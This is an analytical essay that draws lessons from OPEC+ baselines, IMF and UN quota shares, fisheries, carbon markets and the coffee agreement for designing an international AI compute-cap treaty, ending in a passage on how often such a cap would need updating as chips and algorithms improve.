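In April 2020, after the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for oil, OPEC+ agreed that most members would cut output to 22.8% below a baseline. The baseline was usually a member's output in October 2018, though Saudi Arabia and Russia each got a round 11 million barrels a day. The UAE's baseline was 3.168 million, so its quota came to 2.45 million. With a baseline of 3.8 million, the same cut would have left it with 2.93 million. Members fight hardest over baselines because a baseline affects every later cut and increase, while a single cut lasts for months.

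Some members have made voluntary cuts on top of the shared ones. During 2025, eight of them reversed one set of these cuts, worth 2.2 million barrels a day, and began to reverse another in monthly steps, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). They paused in early 2026, raised output every month from April to September, and have kept their targets level since. A monitoring committee meets every two months and can request a full ministerial meeting at any time, according to Shana's *OPEC+ extends production agreement until 2026, plans new capacity assessment*. Decisions need every member's agreement, so a single member can hold up a revision.

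### Reserve figures in the 1980s

If quotas depend on how much oil a country has or could pump, its government gains by reporting a higher figure. The best-known cases of suspected overreporting date from the 1980s, soon after quotas began. In BP's historical data, Kuwait's proved reserves rose from 67 billion barrels to about 93 billion in 1984, the UAE's from 33 billion to 97 billion in 1986, and Saudi Arabia's from 170 billion to 255 billion in 1988. Iran, Iraq and Venezuela also reported large increases.

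The geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère argued in 1998 that governments had raised their oil reserve figures only to get larger quotas. The timing of the increases and the lack of new discoveries large enough to explain them fit this argument. Many of the figures barely changed afterwards, even though Saudi Arabia alone has pumped well over 100 billion barrels since 1988.

Others reply that the old figures were too low. Those estimates came largely from the foreign companies that had run the fields before nationalisation and had reasons to be cautious, and engineers later expected to recover more of the oil. OPEC members discussed using reserves in a quota formula but never adopted such a formula. In 2019 Saudi Arabia published an audit by the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton, which put the country's reserves at 268.5 billion barrels, slightly above the government's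 own figure. Part of the increase was therefore probably real, at least in Saudi Arabia. But geological reasons alone are unlikely to explain why so many governments revised their figures within a few years of each other.

Capacity, the amount a country could pump without restrictions, is easier to check than reserves because it shows up in production. A government can still raise its capacity without misreporting it, by drilling wells its quota doesn't let it use.

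### The UAE's standoff in 2021

By 2021 the UAE could pump about 4 million barrels a day, but its baseline still reflected its output in 2018. That July, most of OPEC+ wanted to raise output by 400,000 barrels a day each month and to extend the agreement from April 2022 to the end of that year. The UAE accepted the increases but refused the extension unless it got a baseline of 3.8 million. Its energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, complained that a third of the country's production had stood idle for two years.

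The talks collapsed on 5 July and the price of oil rose to its highest in almost three years. Thirteen days later the group agreed on new baselines, which took effect in May 2022:

| Million barrels a day | Old baseline | New baseline | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 11.000 | 11.500 | 0.500 |
| Russia | 11.000 | 11.500 | 0.500 |
| Iraq | 4.653 | 4.803 | 0.150 |
| UAE | 3.168 | 3.500 | 0.332 |
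| Kuwait | 2.809 | 2.959 | 0.150 |

The UAE got about half the increase it had asked for. Four other members, none of which had blocked the deal, also got increases, so the five baselines together rose by almost five times the UAE's gain. The UAE's share of the five countries' total went from 9.7% to 10.2%. OPEC+ could win agreement this way because demand for oil was recovering. Under a compute cap, a deal in the same proportions would add 1.6 million H100-equivalents to the total to give one state 330,000.

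### Angola's lower quota

Angola had the opposite problem and could not fill its quota. Its output had fallen from nearly 2 million barrels a day in 2008 to about 1.1 million, as old fields declined and companies drilled too little to replace them. In June 2023 OPEC+ lowered the quotas of Angola, Nigeria and Congo for 2024, pending a review by three outside consultancies, and raised the UAE's by 200,000 barrels a day. In effect, it gave some of the quota those three countries could not use to the UAE, which could produce more.

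In November, after the review, the group set Angola's quota at 1.11 million barrels a day. Angola wanted 1.18 million and said it would produce that much anyway. Three weeks later it announced it was leaving. Its oil minister, Diamantino Azevedo, said the country gained nothing by staying and that the quota conflicted with its policy of stopping the decline in its oil production.

The dispute was over 70,000 barrels a day, and Angola's output in 2024 stayed close to 1.1 million, so the quota would hardly have limited its production that year. Azevedo may have worried more about investors, who might hesitate to pay for new wells in a country with a falling limit. Nigeria stayed in OPEC after its quota rose from a provisional 1.38 million barrels a day to 1.5 million.

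### An outside audit for everyone

After that experience, OPEC+ decided to have outsiders measure every member's capacity by the same test. Ministers ordered a plan in May 2025 and approved it on 30 November. The results were to become the baselines for 2027.

The test is a member's maximum sustainable capacity. Argus gives the definition: the average output of crude oil that a country could reach within 90 days and then keep up for a full year, including planned maintenance. Not every country gets the same assessor:

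| Members | Who measures |
|---|---|
| Most members | DeGolyer and MacNaughton |
| Russia and Venezuela | A firm from outside the United States |
| Iran | Average output in August to October 2026, as estimated by outside publications |

The American firm does not assess these three because they are under sanctions. Iran, Libya and Venezuela currently have no production targets. The rule for Iran also shows the danger of naming a base period in advance. Iran could have gained by pumping more in those three months, but the United States and Israel attacked it in February, so the rule instead measures its capacity during a war.

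The assessors consider planned drilling and new projects. "The process rewards those who invest in their upstream," said the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, meaning investment in finding and producing oil. This addresses the UAE's old complaint that its spending went unrewarded, but the process also gives every member a reason to build capacity and present optimistic plans. OPEC+ intends to repeat the assessment every year, so a member that invests now would not wait long for the reward.

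### The UAE leaves before the results

On 28 April 2026, the UAE announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, before the audit was due to finish in September. OPEC's statute, however, delays a withdrawal until the start of the next calendar year.

The United Arab Emirates had more unused capacity, relative to its size, than the other big producers. Halabi, Itayim and Calik report in Argus that it claimed a capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day, while its target for March was 3.41 million, about 30% lower. Producing the other 1.44 million barrels a day would bring in about $38 billion a year before costs, if oil sold at $72 a barrel and the extra supply did not lower the price. That price is the bottom of the range in which oil has traded since the war began. The state oil company, Adnoc, plans to spend $150 billion over five years, partly to expand production further.

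WAM's *UAE to Quit OPEC* (2026) carries the government's full official statement, which cites the country's national interest and its investment in energy, and says it made "even greater sacrifices" than contributions. Halabi and colleagues think the government wanted flexibility more than a higher quota. An audit could have raised the UAE's baseline, but the other members would still have helped decide how much of its capacity it used.

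The UAE left over politics as well as quotas. It had fallen out with Saudi Arabia over Yemen, Sudan and relations with Israel, and was also considering suspending its membership of the Arab League. Because the war kept tankers from passing freely through the Strait of Hormuz, the UAE pumped only 1.90 million barrels a day in March, far below its quota, so leaving would not immediately flood the market or start a price war. The exit would matter more later, because the UAE was one of the few members with meaningful spare capacity, as the analyst Jorge Leon of Rystad Energy points out in Connor (2026), *UAE quits OPEC in shock move amid energy turmoil*.

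The UAE is the largest producer ever to leave OPEC. Inc. Arabia lists three other recent departures, by Qatar in 2019, Ecuador in 2020 and Angola in 2024. No member left in 2025. Qatar, a small oil producer, left to concentrate on gas, so not every exit came from a dispute over quotas.

### Iraq disputes its number

Iraq and Kazakhstan objected to their capacity figures as soon as they saw the audit's preliminary results. The audit put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq said was too low. Ministers had planned to use the results on 29 November 2026 to set targets for 2027, but they put off the decision, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026).

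Iraq's present quota is 4.431 million barrels a day, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. It wants 5.9 million for 2027, a third more than it has now and a million above its assessed capacity. The request may also exceed Iraq's own estimate of what it can pump. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* cites a Bloomberg report that Iraq puts its capacity at 5.2 million and that the audit found 5 million, slightly more than in the Reuters account. The government argues that years of investment entitle it to a higher limit. It might also have started with a high number so that it could settle for a lower one, as the UAE did in 2021.

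Reuters (2026) reported that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving after Saudi officials rejected its request. The Iraqi oil ministry denied this and called its objection "purely technical". In June it had denied an earlier report that officials had considered leaving. Some in Baghdad think quotas cost the country revenue, while others value Iraq's influence in OPEC and the higher prices that joint cuts bring. American officials have encouraged Iraq to leave because they want more oil on the market and American companies are planning to invest in Iraq.

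Iraq could not use a higher quota now, so it is bargaining over what it may pump once exports recover. The war cut its output to 1.70 million barrels a day in March, about 40% of its target. The war also makes capacity harder to assess. Leon observes that any country producing less than its quota can plausibly call the shortfall temporary. Russia, which pumped 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million, could make that argument too.

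As of early December 2026, the new baselines are still undecided. Members have until the end of March 2027 to raise objections with the consultants, and ministers are due to decide on 6 June, or earlier if the market allows, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). A decision on 6 June would set the 2027 baselines almost halfway through the year. The assessment for 2028 is supposed to start in March, possibly before members have accepted the one for 2027.

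Delegates said current targets would continue through the first quarter. But Johnston (2026) points out in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* that the group neither issued new targets nor explicitly extended the old ones. A year earlier, ministers had confirmed quotas for all of 2026.

### How well the quotas have held

OPEC has lasted more than sixty years, and OPEC+ ten, through wars between members and several collapses in the oil price. Frequent meetings probably helped, because a government that dislikes its quota can accept it more easily for a few months than for a decade, and members can soon correct a bad decision.

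The limits have often been weak. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated in 2014 that members had exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia cut its output deeply, partly to offset other members' overproduction. It abandoned the cuts in 1985 and pumped more, and the oil price roughly halved the next year.

Results in recent years have been better but uneven. Halabi and colleagues give figures for February 2026, when the war had barely begun. The targets are for March, but the main producers had agreed to keep theirs unchanged throughout the quarter.

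| Million barrels a day | Output, February 2026 | Target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.88 | 10.10 | +0.78 |
| Russia | 9.00 | 9.57 | −0.57 |
| Iraq | 4.23 | 4.27 | −0.04 |
| UAE | 3.53 | 3.41 | +0.12 |
| Kuwait | 2.59 | 2.58 | +0.01 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.44 | 1.57 | −0.13 |
| All 18 members with targets | 36.68 | 36.74 | −0.06 |

The total was almost exactly on target only because other countries' shortfalls offset Saudi Arabia's excess. A month later Kazakhstan was 22% over target. Its energy minister had said in 2025 that the government could not order cuts at the three largest fields, which foreign companies help to run. A state whose data centres belong to foreign companies might say the same about compute, so a treaty should require each party to have the legal power to enforce its quota at home.

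OPEC+ expects members that overproduce to compensate by pumping less later. That can work for oil, since a smaller supply next month supports the price. Using less compute later would do little to help if a state had already used the extra chips to train a dangerous model.

The UAE also left despite frequent meetings and several increases in its baseline. Its unused capacity made membership expensive and would let it expand production quickly after leaving. Iraq has threatened to leave but stayed, perhaps partly because only about 10% of its capacity lies above its quota, by the audit's figure. Angola is the exception, since it left with almost no spare capacity.

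### Idle wells and empty data centres

The nearest equivalents to spare wells are power stations, empty data centres and chip factories, none of which would count against a hardware quota.

Suppose the treaty among A, B and C copied the OPEC+ test and divided the cap of 10 million H100-equivalents in proportion to the compute each state could have running within 90 days. At signing, this capacity is 7.2 million for A, 3 million for B and 1.8 million for C, which gives the usual shares of 60%, 25% and 15%.

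| H100-equivalents (millions) | Quota at signing | Quota if C doubles its capacity | Quota if all three double |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 6.00 | 5.22 | 6.00 |
| State B | 2.50 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| State C | 1.50 | 2.61 | 1.50 |
| Capacity above the cap | 2.0 | 3.8 | 14.0 |

By building alone, C gets the same 1.11 million that it would have got in the earlier example when its economy doubled. A and B then have every reason to build as well. If they do, all three are back at their original quotas, but they have paid for 12 million more in capacity that they may not use. They could also go from 10 million to 24 million within about three months if the treaty failed. (Any state would still need the chips, so the most worrying capacity is in chip factories.)

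The outside assessors at OPEC+ can catch a member that exaggerates its capacity, but even an accurate audit rewards a member that builds real capacity to get a larger quota. For compute, inspectors should measure capacity so that the parties know how fast each state could expand, but the treaty should not base shares on these measurements.

Oil quotas exist to raise prices, so a member that exceeds its quota loses part of its gain because the extra oil makes every barrel cheaper. The other members can also punish it by pumping more. In March 2020 Russia refused a deeper cut, and the existing quotas expired at the end of the month. Saudi Arabia then raised its output to about 12 million barrels a day during the pandemic, and oil fell below $20 a barrel. New quotas took effect on 1 May. Under a compute treaty, if A responded to C's cheating by switching on millions of extra chips, A would add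 to the danger the treaty was meant to reduce. The parties would need other penalties, such as refusing to sell C chips.

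## Fixed or revisable shares: what the cases show about incentives and withdrawal

Four members have left OPEC since 2019, although the wider OPEC+ group adjusts its targets several times a year. The IMF has barely changed its members' quota shares since the 2010 reform, and no member has left in that time. The table compares all six regimes, with mackerel representing fish quotas in general.

| | What the parties divide | Changes to the total | Changes to shares | Who decides | Who has left |
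|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF quotas | Contributions, votes and access to loans | Review at least every 5 years, often with no change | Rare and mostly small | Members with 85% of the votes, then each member for its own quota | Nobody since the 1960s |
| UN scale | The bill for the regular budget | Every year | Every 3 years, by formula | General Assembly, with no veto | Only Indonesia, for under two years in the 1960s |
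| Mackerel | Tonnes of fish | Every year | Only in a new deal (2014, 2025) | Consensus of the coastal states in the deal | The Faroe Islands broke away in 2010 |
| EU carbon market | Emission permits | Falls every year | Free permits every 5 years, by formula | Majority votes in the EU | Britain, when it left the EU |
| Kyoto Protocol | Emission limits | Once, for 2013–2020 | Once, at the same time | Each country for its own limit, and three quarters of the parties | Canada, while several others refused a second limit |
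| OPEC+ | Oil production | Several times a year | New baselines every few years | Every member must agree | Qatar, Ecuador, Angola and the UAE |

A member's options after leaving seem to explain more of these exits than how often the shares changed. The UAE had idle wells it wanted to use. A country that left the IMF would lose the right to borrow from it, and no EU country can leave the carbon market without leaving the EU. Six cases this different cannot prove the pattern, but it matters for compute because the parties would not be equally well off outside a treaty. If State A had the strongest chip industry, it could start expanding the day it left, while State C might have no one willing to sell to it.

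### What fixed shares protect

A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and companies will hesitate to build one if their country's quota may shrink before then. Fixed shares reduce that risk. They also give parties less to argue about, as in the Barents Sea, and nothing to gain by inflating their figures.

Fixed shares can also compensate owners for investments they made before the rules existed. Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues (2005), in *The Ten-Year Rule*, accept this argument for carbon permits but point out that it weakens as old plants lose value, typically by 3% to 15% a year. At 15%, only a fifth of the value is left after ten years. AI chips probably lose value even faster, so compensation might justify State A's 60% share in the first quota table but hardly in the third.

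The compensation can also be far too generous. Åhman and colleagues calculate that if companies have to cut emissions by 5%, the permits for the remaining 95% are worth 38 times what the cuts cost. Governments then find it hard to stop providing this compensation. Under an American rule from 2005, power plants were to keep receiving sulphur dioxide permits for decades, based on the fuel they had burned in 1985–1987.

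When shares can be revised, latecomers can obtain one and the parties can correct mistakes in the first allocation. The EU issued too many carbon permits in 2005, but they expired after three years, whereas parties were still fighting over Kyoto's surplus fifteen years after negotiators created it.

### Rising and declining states

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) provides the broadest data on withdrawal. It records 387 cases between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. Governments usually leave, or threaten to, because they want better terms and have failed to get them as members. About half of the governments that leave later return. Governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union,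 negotiated lower costs for itself, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

Declining power made states more likely to withdraw. A state that expects to be weaker later has reason to force a negotiation now, while a rising state can wait and bargain from a stronger position. On this evidence, A is more likely to leave than C. Strict enforcement did not make withdrawals more likely, which is encouraging for a treaty that would need intrusive inspections.

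But C has a reason to wait only if it expects its share to change, so a revision clause shifts some of the risk of withdrawal from C to A.

A's withdrawal would do more damage, because A has most of the chips. In an analysis of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski found that withdrawals in general do not end an organisation, but that losing a founding member can hasten its end. Organisations that lost an economically powerful member seemed more likely to survive, often because they reformed or the member returned. A would be both a founder and economically powerful, so these findings conflict in its case. Compute is also a harder case than most, because B and C could not be expected to keep their limits for long while A expanded freely, whereas the other members of the postal union could have gone on delivering letters without the United States.

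### Agreeing for a limited time

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos proposes resolving this conflict by fixing the terms for a limited period and then renegotiating them. Her evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN Treaty Series, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders judged how uncertain each agreement's consequences were, and another recorded its terms (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). More than half the agreements had an end date, and end dates were more common where the consequences were uncertain. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had one (Koremenos 2020, *The Continent of International Law*).

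An end date insures a state against a bad bargain by binding it for only a few years. The formal model in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* predicts that states will use end dates more when the future is uncertain and governments are cautious, and less when renegotiation is difficult. For compute quotas, uncertainty and caution favour an end date, but talks between rival powers over their AI capacity would be slow and difficult, which weighs against one.

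Renegotiation is also less useful if the parties cannot tell how the agreement has worked. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2003), an earlier model by Koremenos, calls this problem noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. If C's AI industry boomed in the first five years, A might blame the treaty while C insisted that the industry would have grown anyway.

Coffee is the closest parallel to compute in this research. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. In *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, Koremenos (2002) argues that they could not have settled this without an end date, and that the case shows how the right duration can help an agreement survive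 unpredictable shifts in power. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that time Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

Koremenos considers the coffee agreements a success and argues that they ended because members no longer needed them, after Latin American economies had diversified and the United States had won the Cold War. That reading is generous, since the quotas collapsed in July 1989, months before the Berlin Wall fell, because members could not agree on new ones, and coffee prices then dropped steeply. Still, 27 years is a long time for a quota system, and Brazil stayed in even as its share shrank.

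The random sample is weaker evidence about compute than the coffee case. It shows how governments write agreements, but not whether agreements with end dates work better. Most of the sampled agreements are between two countries, and probably few divide a fixed total among rivals.

Clear terms may also end an agreement sooner. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model two parties who can quit at any time and do not know at first which of them the agreement favours. They learn from experience, and a party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that it is the loser. In an earlier abstract, Bowen reports that such agreements can last too long or end too soon, and that vague terms prolong them by slowing the learning. By this logic, A would stay longer under something like the IMF's one page of principles than under the UN's published formula. This would disadvantage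 C, which would have nothing definite to claim under vague principles.

### Exit and escape clauses

Most agreements also let a party withdraw before the agreement ends. In the sample of 234, 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend some of its obligations for a time without leaving. Only 13 have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date, according to *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016).

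The terms of withdrawal clauses seem to depend on what the parties fear. Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties in *Exit, No Exit*, which Helfer summarises in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Notice periods were most often six or twelve months, and longer where parties would be tempted to cheat. Treaties tended to bar withdrawal for longer at the start where the main worry was that a government would later go back on its own promise. Parties to a compute treaty would have both worries, so if they followed the same pattern, they would choose a long notice period and bar withdrawal for the first few years, as the Paris Agreement did for three.

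States seldom use these clauses, but withdrawals are concentrated in a few treaties and countries. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, all from 191 of the 5,416 treaties he examined. Huikuri (2023) found that India, Ecuador and Indonesia account for 121 of the 176 investment treaties that one party ended on its own between 1995 and 2021. The low average is therefore a poor guide to the risk of withdrawal when members are already quarrelling over their shares.

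An escape clause might relieve some of the pressure to revise shares or leave. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two identical countries that agree to keep trade barriers low, though each occasionally faces intense pressure at home to raise them. The escape clause lets a country raise its barriers for one period if it pays a penalty. If the penalty is too low, both countries keep using the clause and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a country under severe pressure abandons the agreement.

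A moderate penalty keeps both countries in the agreement. It also makes the agreement easier to conclude, because neither country is permanently bound to the original division of the gains. Rosendorff and Milner contrast this with James Fearon's finding that states bargain harder at the start when they expect an agreement to last. C would bargain harder over a permanent 15% share than over a 15% share for five years.

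Experience with world trade rules supports only part of this theory. Countries used the main escape clause, which could oblige them to compensate exporters, only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They invoked the less burdensome anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. But Helfer cites later research showing that compensation and retaliation became insignificant, so the penalty was probably not what kept the system intact.

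An escape clause is a poor fit for compute because a year of extra chips could do lasting harm, whereas exporters can recover from a year of high tariffs. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties have often omitted such clauses, though they attribute this to steadier domestic politics. A safer clause would let C exceed its quota only by renting unused quota from A or B, which would keep the total under the cap.

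### How states would try to raise their shares

If the parties revise shares by formula, each will try to improve its own figures. This has happened with carbon permits. *Short-Run Allocation of Emissions Allowances and Long-Term Goals for Climate Policy* (2012) reports that updating allocations gives companies a reason to change their behaviour. Recent use is the most obvious basis for a compute formula, but also one of the worst.

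Suppose A, B and C reset their quotas every five years in proportion to what each has used. C needs only 1.2 million of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while A and B use their full quotas:

C's new quota = 10 million × 1.2 / (6 + 2.5 + 1.2) = 1.24 million

If C left its spare chips idle, it would lose about 260,000 H100-equivalents of quota, so it would rather run them on work of little value. If C instead had enough demand for 3 million, it could still use only the 1.5 million it is allowed, so the formula would give it 1.5 million again. C's share can therefore fall, but it can rise only if A or B leaves quota idle, and both have the same reason as C not to. The shares would stay the same each time the treaty recalculated them, every five years.

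Böhringer and Lange (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, show that updating shares by past use can be efficient in a closed carbon market, where the permit price depends only on the companies inside. Every company then has the same extra incentive to emit, and a higher permit price offsets it. In an open market, where the price is set outside, permits should not depend on a company's earlier decisions. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* finds that, in a closed market, updating affects companies' decisions to enter or leave much as fixed shares do. But these results depend on trade, and if states could not buy and sell compute quota, C would have no way to act on its unmet demand.

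Using old data reduces the reward for inflating the figures. Åhman and colleagues proposed basing carbon permits on what a plant did ten years earlier. At a discount rate of 10%, a permit ten years from now is worth 39% of one today (1/1.1¹⁰), so the reward falls by about 60%. A government that cares about its long-term position might discount the future by only 3% a year, and the reward would then fall by about a quarter. Old data would also widen C's shortfall. At the growth rate in the UN example, a ten-year delay would leave its quota 20 points behind.

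A formula based on capacity would reward building for its own sake, as OPEC's baselines do. GDP and population are much harder to change but a poor guide to how much compute a country can use. Under a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, the United States would get roughly 0.4 million by population and 2.5 million by income, compared with 7.2 million by grandfathering. Many poor countries would get quota they lacked the money and electricity to use.

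GDP is probably the best of these bases, since it partly reflects a country's ability to use chips and other institutions already check the figures. It could gradually replace historical shares, as surveys did in the Georges Bank formula.

### Could the leader lock in its lead?

Even a good formula will not help if the largest holders can block its use, as the United States can at the IMF. A large compute quota could bring wealth and better technology as well as votes, because the holder could use the extra compute to design chips, improve algorithms and strengthen its economy. If shares depended on GDP, this growth would entitle the holder to a larger quota.

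A modest technical advantage in using compute could compound quickly. If A starts with four times as many chips as C, and each year improves the work it gets from each chip by 10% more than C does, then after ten years A would get more than ten times as much work from its chips as C (4 × 1.1¹⁰ = 10.4). Fish and IMF quotas do not compound like this. A larger mackerel quota pays for better boats but does not make the stock grow, and a larger IMF quota does little to make a rich country richer.

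The 10% figure is invented, and there is no record of states under a compute cap that could be used to estimate a real one. Algorithms also spread, because researchers publish and change jobs and competitors copy one another. While the cap held, A could not use its profits to get more chips, which it could do without a treaty. Compute would probably entrench a leader faster than money or fish, but how much faster depends mainly on how well C can copy A's methods.

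The leader can reply that it will not sign without some assurance that its position will last. The objection is serious because a treaty that C considers fair does not help C if A stays out. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, argue against grandfathering of emissions but cite earlier work that defends a moderate amount of it as a realistic basis for negotiations. The United States has also been more willing to support IMF quota increases that leave shares unchanged. But the assurance need not be permanent, and A could reasonably ask to keep its share for about as long as the chips it owned at signing will last.

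### Softening large changes in share

The simplest protection for A is a limit on how much a quota can change at each revision. The UN gave up such limits, and the IMF's new principles leave theirs vague. The EU's carbon benchmarks are a better model because they set a minimum change as well as a maximum, so a cautious maximum cannot freeze the shares.

Minimum shares take little from other members when they protect small members, as Ireland's Hague Preferences do in some EU fisheries, but much more when they protect the leader. If the treaty guaranteed A at least 50%, this would make no difference at first, because the formula gives A 52.2% after ten years. If A and B did not grow, the guarantee would take effect once C's economy passed 35 units, up from 15 at signing. Any further increase in C's share would then come entirely from B's. The UN's 22% ceiling shifts costs to other members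 in the same way.

Phased transfers have the best record, in Britain's fishing deal with the EU and on Georges Bank. But they fail if the parties keep restarting the timetable. Robiou du Pont and colleagues show this for climate targets. If researchers use a country's latest emissions as the new starting point each time they redraw its path to its fair share, a country that has done too little gets an easier target each time. Suppose A's share had to fall steadily from 60% to 45% over ten years. If the parties began a new ten-year path to 45% after five years, A would still have 48.75% in year ten. If they restarted every five years, A would never reach 45%.

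Their alternative is to apply fair shares at once and let high emitters make up the difference by paying for cuts abroad. For compute, C could receive its full 2.61 million H100-equivalents at the first revision and rent 1.11 million of them back to A and B until their surplus chips wore out. Nobody would have to switch off working chips, and C would be paid for waiting. The rentals would need an end date, or A could keep its old quota indefinitely by paying for it.

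The quota transfers in the 2025 mackerel deal offer some support for such compensation. New Zealand's buybacks of fishing quota were costly, which is a reason not to compensate A for every cut.

Separating votes from quotas would keep a large share from becoming a veto. The UN's record supports this remedy, since its shares have changed considerably under a rule of one vote per member. In a treaty of three states, however, A would be unlikely to accept one vote each, because B and C could then outvote it on everything. The coffee exporters did not separate votes from quotas, but Brazil still could not use the votes that came with its large quota to keep that quota after the agreement expired.

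## How often compute limits would need updating as chips and algorithms improve

A compute cap becomes looser every year as technology improves, even if the parties protect their shares of it. If A, B and C left their cap of 10 million H100-equivalents unchanged for five years, it would then allow as much AI as a cap 8 times or 24,000 times as high would have allowed at signing, depending on which current estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The cap would therefore need updating at least once a year, while the shares could probably wait much longer.

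### Chips

The world's installed AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured. The total is uncertain because nobody knows where all the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips but has traced only 15.7 million to specific companies, and has identified the data centres that house about 15%.

Individual chips are also getting faster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) equates five Nvidia H100s (2022) with 16 A100s (2020), which makes the H100 3.2 times as fast. The B200 (2024) is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Speed per chip has therefore grown by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 a year. Performance per dollar improves more slowly, by a factor of about 1.3 a year in the 2024 data that Barnett uses. If that rate still holds, most of the growth in installed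 compute comes from higher spending, which must have roughly doubled in a year.

### Algorithms

If, over a year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, each chip provides three times as much "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for algorithmic progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress that are close to threefold a year. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of open models' prices found about threefold.

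Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Three of the four concern training. The fourth, which Tadepalli relies on most, measures the drop in compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Alone, it gives 3.2-fold, but it comes from a small set of open models over a short period.

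Researchers also disagree about how much of this progress depends on scale. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with an older design, the LSTM, and with the transformer, the design behind today's models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the gap is several hundredfold. By this method, total efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes that help large models more than small ones. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends heavily on the extrapolation.

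Progress at a small, fixed scale does look slower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

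Developers could not keep scaling up compute under a cap, so estimates of algorithmic progress from years when compute grew rapidly may overstate how quickly the cap would become outdated. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, a company that measures a threefold gain while tripling its training compute might have measured only a 2.5-fold gain at constant compute. Davidson expects the bias to be small because companies probably compare new algorithms with recent ones rather than decade-old ones. Companies hold most of the data needed to check this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from public test results, had too few models of different sizes to examine the effect of scale.

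### A sudden change in OpenAI's data

Progress may also have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until the bend in February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

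This does not mean that efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because a model's loss also falls when the developer trains it with more compute, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two causes. The steep part of the line also covers less than a year. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall may not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart, which fits this explanation fairly well.

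Two broader indices of AI capability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence for any particular growth rate, but it is a good reason not to fix a rate permanently in a treaty.

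### The longest interval between updates

Suppose that efficiency grows by a factor a each year and nobody changes the cap. After t years, the same hardware can do aᵗ times as much as at signing. If the parties will tolerate drift up to a factor k, they have to update the cap before aᵗ exceeds k. The longest interval is therefore:

t = ln k / ln a

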